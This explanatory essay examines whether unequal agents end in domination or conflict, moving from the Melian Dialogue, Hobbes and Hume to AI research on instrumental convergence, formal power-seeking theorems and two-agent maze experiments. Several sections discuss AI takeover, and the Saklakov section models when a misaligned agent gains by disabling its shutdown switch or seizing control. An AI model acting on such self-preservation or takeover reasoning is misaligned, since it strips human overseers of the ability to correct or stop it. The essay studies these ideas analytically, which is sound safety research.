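# Does competition between agents of unequal power end in domination or conflict?

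## What the question is and the ideas it needs

An agent, as economists and AI researchers use the word, is anything that has goals and acts on them, including people, animals, companies, states and some computer programs. Agents often want the same land, food or money, and one is often much stronger than the rest. If the stronger agent doesn't care about the others, it may trade with, tax, ignore, push aside, rule or kill them. To find out which outcome is most likely, political scientists have studied wars, historians have studied colonial conquest, biologists have studied animal fights and economists have studied laboratory games. AI researchers took up the question more recently, because they may be building something stronger than people.

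Nearly all of these outcomes came up in one episode of the long war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, an island that Sparta had colonised. Melos had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land, and then turned hostile. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate. The Athenian historian Thucydides recorded the talks in the *Melian Dialogue*, though he partly composed the speeches himself to fit what he thought the occasion called for. The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute to Athens. The Melians asked to stay neutral, and neither side gave way.

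According to the text at Fordham University, the Athenians then built a wall around the city. The Melians twice captured parts of it, but reinforcements came from Athens, someone inside betrayed the city, and Melos surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and later sent 500 colonists to live there.

| Outcome | What the stronger party does | At Melos |
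|---|---|---|
| Trade | Exchanges goods or services on terms that both accept | Nobody proposed it |
| Taxation | Leaves the weaker party in place and takes a regular share of what it produces | The Athenian offer |
| Neglect | Leaves the weaker party alone | The Melian request |
| Displacement | Takes the land or other resources and puts them to its own use | The 500 colonists |
| Subjugation | Takes direct control of the weaker party's lives and labour | The women and children |
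| Destruction | Kills the weaker party | The grown men |

The edges are blurry. A heavy enough tax amounts to subjugation, and displacement kills when there is nowhere else to go.

The Athenians refused to leave Melos alone, although neglect looks like the easiest choice for a strong party when the weak one has little worth taking. Their main concern was the many other islands they ruled, whose people they thought would see a free island nearby as proof of Athenian weakness. The envoys said that Melian friendship would therefore hurt Athens more than Melian hostility. The Melians replied that an attack on a neutral would drive every other neutral to join Athens's enemies. Both arguments are about how onlookers would react, so a model with only two parties would leave them out.

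### Domination without fighting

Domination is a lasting state in which the stronger party decides what the weaker one gets. Conflict is fighting, which destroys part of what the parties compete for. Either can occur without the other. Athens and Sparta fought on and off for 27 years, and for most of that time neither could dictate to the other. Many Aegean islands had submitted to Athens and paid it tribute, and while they obeyed, Athens had no need to fight them. Someone who counted only battles would miss Athens's domination of those islands.

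The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), used "war" more broadly, to mean any period in which people are plainly ready to fight. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. An armed stand-off is a war by his definition, but it is not a conflict in the narrower sense because it has destroyed nothing.

Why would a weak party submit? The standard tool for such questions is expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how much it wants that outcome. For each action open to it, it multiplies the utility of every possible result by the probability of that result and adds up the products. Then it picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the Melians gave freedom the value 1, destruction the value 0, and life as a tributary some value *t* in between. If they fight,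 and have a probability *p* of staying free, the expected utility of fighting is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and they should fight only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.3 they need better than a 30% chance. As *p* falls towards zero, even a wretched *t* makes submission the better choice. So a hopelessly weaker party has reason to give in without a fight, and the stronger one can take nearly everything and still have peace. (The bargaining model that political scientists apply to war adds the costs of fighting and the stronger side's own calculation.)

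Much of the dialogue is in effect an argument about *p* and *t*. The Athenians argued that *p* was low, because hope ruins people who stake everything on it and the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. They also tried to raise *t* by pointing out that Melos would keep its country. The Melians answered that luck in war is sometimes more even than the two sides' numbers, that they trusted the gods to favour the just, and that Sparta would be ashamed to abandon its kin. They saw submission as despair. They may have overestimated *p*, or they may have valued life as tributaries so little that a slim chance was enough. In the second case, better information about the odds would not have stopped the war.

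### Why almost any agent has a use for power

Agents are unaligned when none of them values the others' goals or welfare as ends in themselves. They need not hate each other. The Athenian envoys made no complaint against Melos and wanted to see it "preserved for the good of us both", but they cared about Melian lives only for the sake of tribute and reputation, and stopped caring when the Melians refused to submit.

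Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Hobbes defined it in nearly the same way, as a man's "present means to obtain some future apparent good". In models of war, power has a narrower meaning, the chance of winning a fight. A rich trading city may have a lot of power in the first sense and still lose most battles. Disempowerment is the loss of an agent's ability to affect what happens to it. A person can be comfortable and well fed but still disempowered if someone else decides whether they keep getting food.

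An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. For most people money is an instrumental goal, and so is power. Hobbes thought this was why people have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argued that even people who would be content with moderate means have to get more, because otherwise they cannot be sure of keeping what they have.

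*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes a related argument about machines. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he asked his audience to imagine a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with chess as they do with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts. Omohundro concluded that, without careful design, it would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called such tendencies drives and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer may be able to remove one but has to know that it is there.

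In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In his version, some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without one, as most people do when they fill out a tax return.

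The argument may also apply to agents with modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, if it gave up nothing by acquiring resources, go on acquiring them to keep checking that it had made 32. Bostrom also doesn't expect intelligence alone to solve the problem. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi.

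Two of Bostrom's qualifications apply to contests between unequal agents. Grabbing resources may not benefit an agent that competes with others of similar power, and he admitted that nobody fully understood how the presence of several powerful agents would affect this. He also thought that a machine calculating pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying them. A widening gap in power could cause that switch without any change in the machine's goal.

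Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the aims on such lists are forms of power. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis as mathematical theorems. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents do not necessarily pursue something because it is useful. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will disempower humanity therefore has to show that they would want power enough to pursue it despite the consequences. This is a good objection to the thesis as a forecast about AI systems in general, since some of them may turn out to have scruples. It is weaker against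 agents that are unaligned by definition, because they lack such scruples and only the effort and risk involved could deter them.

### Equality, inequality and where the danger lies

In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys tell the Melians that questions of right arise only between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can and the weak ...". In a more recent translation, justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". The envoys add that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that Melos would do the same if it had Athens's power. If they were right, the character and aims of the stronger party hardly matter, which is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis implies.

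Hobbes saw danger in equality. He argued that people are roughly equal by nature, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Equal ability gives everyone an equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies and try to "destroy or subdue one another". Since anyone may attack, he thought the most reasonable protection is to strike first, and to keep mastering others until no remaining power is large enough to be a threat. Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", or distrust, for safety; and glory, for reputation. All three were present at Melos, where the envoys talked about extending the empire, about its security, and about how it looked to its subjects.

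Part of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish conflict from domination. Hobbes explains that near-equals fight because each has a real hope of winning. The envoys describe what a far stronger party can demand. Both could be right, in which case growing inequality would bring less fighting and more domination. But Melos fits this pattern badly, because the two sides fought despite being hopelessly unequal. Hobbes's equals also stop being equal if one of them masters the rest.

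The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered an extreme case of unequal power in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought that rules of justice and property exist only because they are useful to the people who keep them. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could not resist and could never make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". People would be obliged by humanity, but not by justice, to treat these creatures gently, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, takes Hume to mean that people owe justice only to members of a society of more or less equals.

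Resentment matters here because it can deter opponents. Omohundro noted, crediting Carl Shulman, that an agent in a conflict might gain by giving itself a desire for retribution, even if acting on it would harm the agent too, and letting its opponents see that desire. Hume's creatures can feel resentment, but it doesn't deter anyone because they cannot act on it.

Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the American Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity", in dealing with them. This makes his argument less reassuring, because compassion was the only check it left on the stronger party, and by his own account compassion had failed between humans. Unaligned agents do not have even that check. If one of them were as far above the others as people are above Hume's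 creatures, the weaker ones would be safe only while they were useful or too much trouble to remove.

### Why the question is live now

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it, and said it would end human self-determination even if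 nobody died. A takeover in his sense is therefore a form of domination, likely accompanied by conflict.

Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, pointed out that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). That is a reason to doubt that people could keep control, but not evidence of what the stronger party would do next, which could still be trade, taxation or neglect.

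## Does wanting power mean wanting others to have less?

A person who learns to swim gains power without taking any from others. A farmer who diverts a stream onto his own fields also gains power, but the farmers downstream lose some, even if he has nothing against them. A jailer has power over a prisoner only because the prisoner has lost it. The instrumental convergence thesis, that almost any goal gives an agent a use for power, is compatible with all three cases. Several researchers have formalized the thesis mathematically, and most of their proofs are about the first kind of gain, where nobody else loses power.

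### Taking from places one doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), imagined a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what resources the agent has next. The agent may care about some regions and be indifferent to others. MIRI, the research institute where both men worked, summarized the main result in *New paper* (2015): highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to justify extracting them.

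Suppose an agent cares only about a factory in one region, and people live in a meadow in the next. Clearing the meadow takes 3 units of energy and yields 10, so the agent would gain 7. If the inhabitants offer a trade worth 8, the agent trades. If better machines later reduce the energy needed to 1, the agent gains 9 by clearing the meadow, so it stops trading. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* describes the general rule that such agents cooperate only while they gain more from it than from force, and leave people alone only if they value the state of the places where people live.

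This calculation includes neither the inhabitants' welfare nor any wish to harm them. They lose their meadow the way the downstream farmers lose their water. Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not intend the result to be surprising. Tarsney objects that they had to assume a lot about the environment to get it, so it gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

### Keeping options open

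Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did without regions and resources. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows the plan with the highest total reward. It counts later rewards for less, according to a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next step relative to this one. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

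POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it plays perfectly. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either switch off for good or enter a house, where it can settle in the kitchen or the attic. We know only that its reward for each of these three states is a random number between 0 and 1. If it switches off, its reward averages 1/2. In the house it can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power there. Turner and colleagues got the same two values for the matching states of a slightly larger example.

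Their theorems don't depend on the rewards being random in this particular way. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to off, kitchen and attic in six ways. Off gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four a patient robot does better in the house. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean that for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reshuffling them make the option that leaves more open at least as good as the other. The proof requires that the larger set of options contain a copy of the smaller one, after some states swap names.

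The majority that favours staying on grows with the number of options. If the robot could settle in any of 99 rooms, and all the rewards differed, being switched off would be best in one of every 100 reshuffles of the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, although most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

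More power isn't always worth a longer route. In one example, a longer route leads to three end states and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The longer route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but with random rewards it is the best choice only a third of the time, when the highest reward is in the state that the direct route can't reach.

In all these examples the robot is alone in the house. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say plainly that nobody yet understands formally if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. They do cite experiments with games in which an artificial player that minimised a human's control over the game behaved as an adversary, and one that maximised it was helpful. So an agent that wants others to have less is bad company, but the theorems don't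 show that an agent seeking power for itself would want that. (Later researchers put two agents in simulated mazes to find out.)

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about an agent's goals and surroundings. His agent faces a decision tree, where the agent chooses the branch at some forks and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. Any plan for getting through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries it can still choose from.

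To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, makes no combination of utilities impossible, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally. He then asks which of two positions such an agent would choose, under four definitions of "more power".

| Definition | Position A gives more power than B when | What a random agent does |
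|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some outcomes in B swap names | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after such a swap | Chooses A more often than B |

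When A includes B, A is never worse for the agent, because its favourite lottery in B is also available in A. A also has at least one lottery that B lacks, and some utility functions rank that lottery above everything in B. Agents with those utility functions choose A, while indifferent agents choose A or B with equal probability, so A is more likely to be chosen. Under interiority, no agent is indifferent, because it can always improve on its favourite lottery in B by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and A still contains the improved lottery.

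Survival roughly fits inclusion. The only lottery available to a dead agent is whatever happens without it, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority because they help with nearly anything an agent attempts, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

Agents will also take risks for such power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 in its present position, 0.8 in a more powerful one, and 0 if it tries to move up and fails. It should try if the chance of failure is below 25%.

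The definitions that allow outcomes to swap names are less reliable, because they can count extra options as power even when those options all lead towards things the agent doesn't want. Suppose B is a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. In A the agent can choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If X and Y swap names, B's lottery becomes one of A's two, so A gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers X to Y chooses B and an agent that prefers Y chooses A, so if the two preferences are equally likely, the agent is as likely to choose B as A.

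### The easy to please and the hard to please

Most real choices close off some options and open others, and all four definitions may fail to rank such choices. Tarsney proved that no other definition can fix this, because any definition that ranks every possible pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict what random agents do.

His proof uses two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. Say there are four possible outcomes. In Veto the agent rules out one of them, and the other three get a 1/3 chance each. In Boost it raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent finds every outcome but one perfectly good, and a hard-to-please agent finds every outcome but one worthless. Their expected utilities are:

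| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney's assumptions about ignorance allow a population made up almost entirely of agents who are easy to please, or almost entirely of agents who are hard to please. Veto should rank above Boost for agents who are easy to please and below it for those who are hard to please, so any single ranking is wrong about at least one type, and a tie is wrong about both.

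The two types would probably also treat a weaker neighbour differently. An easy-to-please agent mainly needs to prevent a few disasters, so it can ignore a neighbour that can't cause one. A hard-to-please agent is trying to bring about a rare outcome, and may have a use for everything the neighbour owns.

This difficulty shrinks when an agent has a chance of getting nearly everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No utility function ranks any position above it, so both types like it best, since each can pick its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very large downsides.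 In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope to come close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. So the further one agent pulls ahead of the rest, the less we need to know about its goals to guess that it will want more power.

### Power over a pizza

One agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them proposed other toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

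Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, one diner has the power to get olives only if the others lack the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek to disempower others to some extent. Tarsney considers this plausible but doesn't prove it, and he leaves to future work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

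Unaligned agents may defer out of fear, though not out of kindness. A subject who always obeys takes no options away from the ruler, so wanting power gives the ruler no reason to get rid of him. The ruler does have a reason if the subject might one day disobey, or if the ruler has a better use for the subject's land. One agent's power can also come at another's expense over one thing but not over others. For example, two states that both want the same harbour may have no quarrel about anything else.

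### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that something can be valuable to have and still not worth pursuing. His example is that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. His main case against the convergence thesis doesn't depend on this example.

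He worked out which choices would be rational for Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with random desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With more acts, or a series of choices, he found that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow her more choices later.

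Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance because of how averages work. An act with one certain result is worth as much to her as that result, which may be very good or very bad. An act with many possible results is worth their average, which is rarely extreme. If her desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for an even gamble over two results and 0.5 for one over four. When there are three or more acts, the one with the widest spread is the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst.

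Sia's tendency to favour options that leave her more choices can shorten her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more later choices, so a randomly chosen Sia is more likely to play. An agent can therefore favour future options without any bias towards survival, let alone power. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its desires either.

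Gallow doubts that these biases make Sia a danger to people. Trying to exterminate humanity might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because the result could depend on how humans responded. Other agents also tend to force decisions on her, so a world without them might offer her fewer choices. Even if she were somewhat more likely to kill everyone than to take up gardening, she might be unlikely to do either.

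Gallow and Tarsney differ largely because they count different things as outcomes. Gallow's outcomes include the choices that led to them, because Sia might care about those too. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may hate to stop to collect atoms. Nothing she could reach by staying alive is then exactly the same as what would follow her death, so Tarsney's inclusion never strictly holds. Gallow's version is more general, but Tarsney's better fits an agent that cares only about results, such as how many digits it ends up with.

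Some people have objected to Gallow that a superintelligence could gain power with little downside. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this objection assumes we know what the superintelligence wants. His reply holds for downsides such as boredom or guilt. But the chance of failure depends on how strong the other side is, so a large enough lead in power reduces it whatever the agent wants.

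### Carlsmith's argument and the question of degree

Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity sets out its steps separately, which makes it easy to see where such objections apply. In the lightly edited version that Thorstad gives, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
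3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad thinks the usual defence of this argument fails to distinguish three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third is strong enough to take Carlsmith's argument to full disempowerment. Most people pursue money, but very few try to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

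Misalignment alone doesn't close the gap, because it comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that AI systems pick up unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that such examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model understands instructions too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

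The answer shows that the model can give the answer a decent agent would give. It is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, and Thorstad himself notes that a system that aimed to disempower people would gain nothing by saying so.

His objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues are stronger. Suppose the off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the robot can choose from ten such states, the kitchen and the attic, then ten out of twelve reshuffles of twelve different rewards put the highest one in Dreamland. By the theorems' reasoning, most robots would lock themselves in there. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. But if a clever agent would stay out because it sees that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to how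 agents treat the off switch.

Thorstad also doubts that a reshuffled reward function describes what an agent could easily have wanted. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers makes him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more reshuffles in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become one. Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They note that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

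There are some good replies. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He also considers agents that dislike power-seeking for its own sake, and points out that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for it. (Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because people train these systems.)

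How much an agent must want power before it tries to disempower others also depends on how much stronger it is. Trying to rule the world would take a human a lifetime and almost certainly fail, so even people who strongly want power seldom try. An agent far ahead of everyone else might disempower them with little effort, or as a side effect of some other project. If it is also unaligned, it has none of the scruples that Thorstad appeals to, and a small gain would be enough to motivate it.

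### An agent that expects someone to switch it off

Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is also different from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that the two are connected. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tried to work out when one leads to the other.

His agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running, and discounts the future by γ. At every step there is a probability *p* that humans switch it off permanently, after which it earns nothing. It can instead confront them, which means disabling the switch or seizing control. That costs it *C* once, along with the current step's reward, and removes the danger for ever. The value of staying peaceful is

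1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

and the value of confronting at once is

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

The agent gains by confrontation if *C* is smaller than the difference:

*C* < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

| Discount factor γ | Chance of shutdown per step *p* | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 48.75 steps of reward |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.74 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never pays, even at no cost |

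Here, patience affects the choice of confrontation more than the risk of shutdown does. The impatient agent has a 50% chance of being shut down at every step and still doesn't choose confrontation, while the patient one would give up almost 49 steps of reward to remove a 1% risk. If an agent loses only one step of reward through confrontation, confrontation is worthwhile whenever its γ is above 1/(1 + √*p*), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk.

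Saklakov writes that a misaligned agent will want to confront humans for "almost all reward functions" and credits this to Turner and colleagues, who proved something weaker. In the example with the robot and the house, a third of the reshuffles make switching off the best choice. Under Saklakov's own inequality, a misaligned agent also does better in many cases by avoiding confrontation. His result that an aligned agent never confronts anyone is true by construction, because he represents alignment as an enormous *C*.

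The agent in this model has no general wish for humans to have less. It confronts them only because they can switch it off. If we set *p* to zero, confrontation loses it one step of reward plus *C*, so it leaves them alone however patient it is. The meadow model is nearly the reverse, because the inhabitants there posed no threat and the agent wanted what they had.

Two of Saklakov's assumptions push the result towards conflict. The first is that a takeover always succeeds, so the balance of strength between the two sides has no effect. If a takeover could fail and failure meant shutdown, the patient agent would need a chance of success above about 51% to make the attempt worthwhile, even if it had no other drawback. The second is that the agent earns as much after the takeover as before, so human cooperation is worth nothing to it. If it would lose half its income without people, the patient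 agent would do better to accept the 1% risk.

Saklakov then adds a human player who can trust the agent or strike first. If the agent would gain from confrontation, the human foresees this and strikes, so peace is not stable. If the agent would lose from confrontation, the two can leave each other alone. This argument is close to Hobbes's case for attacking before being attacked. It depends on each side having only two options, with nothing to negotiate.

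The inequality itself leaves room for negotiation, because the humans can change the risk of shutdown. Suppose the patient agent would lose 10 steps of reward by confronting them. It attacks if the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, but it does better to stay peaceful if the humans cut that risk to about 0.12% and it believes they will keep it that low.

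## A fast learner beside a slow one: experiments in simulated mazes

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) put two agents into the same simulated maze and measured the power of each to see whether one agent's power leaves the other worse off. In their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, they asked whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default.

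Harris and Suo call the agents H, for human, and A, for AI. Each occupies one cell of a grid, and at every step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. H learns first. It gets a random goal and learns the best way to pursue it while A moves at random, so H treats A as part of the environment. Harris and Suo then freeze H's behaviour, give A its own goal, and let A learn the best way to pursue it given how H behaves. They repeat this for many pairs of goals.

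A is the stronger agent because of the order in which the two learn. It has no extra moves or speed, but it has learned what H will do in every situation, while H keeps acting as if A were still wandering. Harris and Suo meant this to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed.

To measure power they adapted the formula of Turner and colleagues, which averages how well an agent can do over the goals it might have. For H, when the two agents are in the pair of positions *s*, it becomes

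POWER_H(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*_H(*s*) − *R*_H(*s*)]

*V*_H(*s*) is the total discounted reward H collects from *s* onwards if it keeps to its frozen behaviour while A plays its best response. The rest of the formula for H's power is the same as in the single-agent case, except that the average is over all pairs of goals. A's power has the same form, but *V*_A(*s*) is the most that A can collect against the frozen H. H's power therefore measures how well its existing behaviour works once A has adapted to it, rather than the most H could achieve.

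A goal in these experiments assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of positions. H may do well in the top corner when A is in the centre and badly in the same corner when A is somewhere else, so every move by A changes how well H can do, even if the two never touch. The competition that Harris and Suo found depends on each agent caring where the other stands. If each had cared only about its own cell, and could walk through the other, neither could have affected the other, and their power would have been exactly uncorrelated over all the pairs of positions.

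### Nine cells

The experiments began with a three-by-three grid, which has 81 pairs of positions. An agent in the centre can reach any cell within two steps, but an agent in a corner may need four, so the centre normally gives more power.

When the two agents had identical goals, they had equal power in every pair of positions. H had more power when A was in the centre, and had slightly more in a corner with A in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with A in a corner (0.914). An agent is therefore better off giving the better position to a more capable agent that has exactly the same goals.

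Harris and Suo then drew the two goals independently. H now did best when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. It did worse when both were in the centre, and worse still when H was in a corner. Over all 81 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' power was about −0.5, on a scale from −1 (one always has more when the other has less) to 1 (they rise and fall together). Even though the goals were unrelated, the positions that suited one agent tended to be bad for the other, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

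A's power hardly depended on H's position, so the correlation of −0.5 doesn't measure how much the agents want each other to have less. Harris and Suo think this is because A could exploit H's predictable behaviour almost perfectly from anywhere. H had reason to want A in a worse position, but A had almost no reason to want the same for H, and this one-sided conflict is enough to produce the correlation. Suppose H's power rises by 1 for each unit of improvement in its own position and falls by 0.58 for each unit of improvement in A's, while A's power depends only on A's position. The correlation is then −0.5, although A gains nothing when H loses.

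Tarsney left open the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal. On this small grid, it would have been one for the weaker agent, which gained if the stronger agent had fewer options. The weaker agent's options barely affected how well the stronger agent did.

Harris and Suo also tried mixtures, in which the two agents had identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' power rose to zero when that probability reached about 20%. They warn that the figure depends strongly on this way of mixing goals, so it is weak evidence of how closely a real AI system's goals would need to match ours.

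### The corridor

The larger maze has 31 cells, with junctions, corridors and dead ends, and therefore 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions. Here Harris and Suo used only independent goals and compared short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). A reward ten steps away is worth practically nothing to a short-sighted agent, but 90% of an immediate reward to a far-sighted one. Short-sighted agents have the most power at junctions, where several cells are within reach at once, while far-sighted agents have the most near the middle of the maze.

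After experiments with a single agent, Harris had suggested that far-sighted agents might compete more because they value the same few central places. At first, short-sighted agents competed more in the maze: the correlation was about −0.54 for them and −0.32 for far-sighted agents. But the agents could still pass through each other, so both could stand in the middle at once.

Harris and Suo then forbade them to share a cell, which left 930 pairs of positions.

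| Correlation between H's power and A's | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule reduced the conflict of interest because both now did better by keeping apart. Without the rule, H had more power when A was beside it in a corridor (0.680) than when A was further off at a junction (0.653), because A had fewer options in the corridor. With the rule, H had less power when A was beside it (0.640) than when A was at the junction (0.651), because adjacent agents block each other's way.

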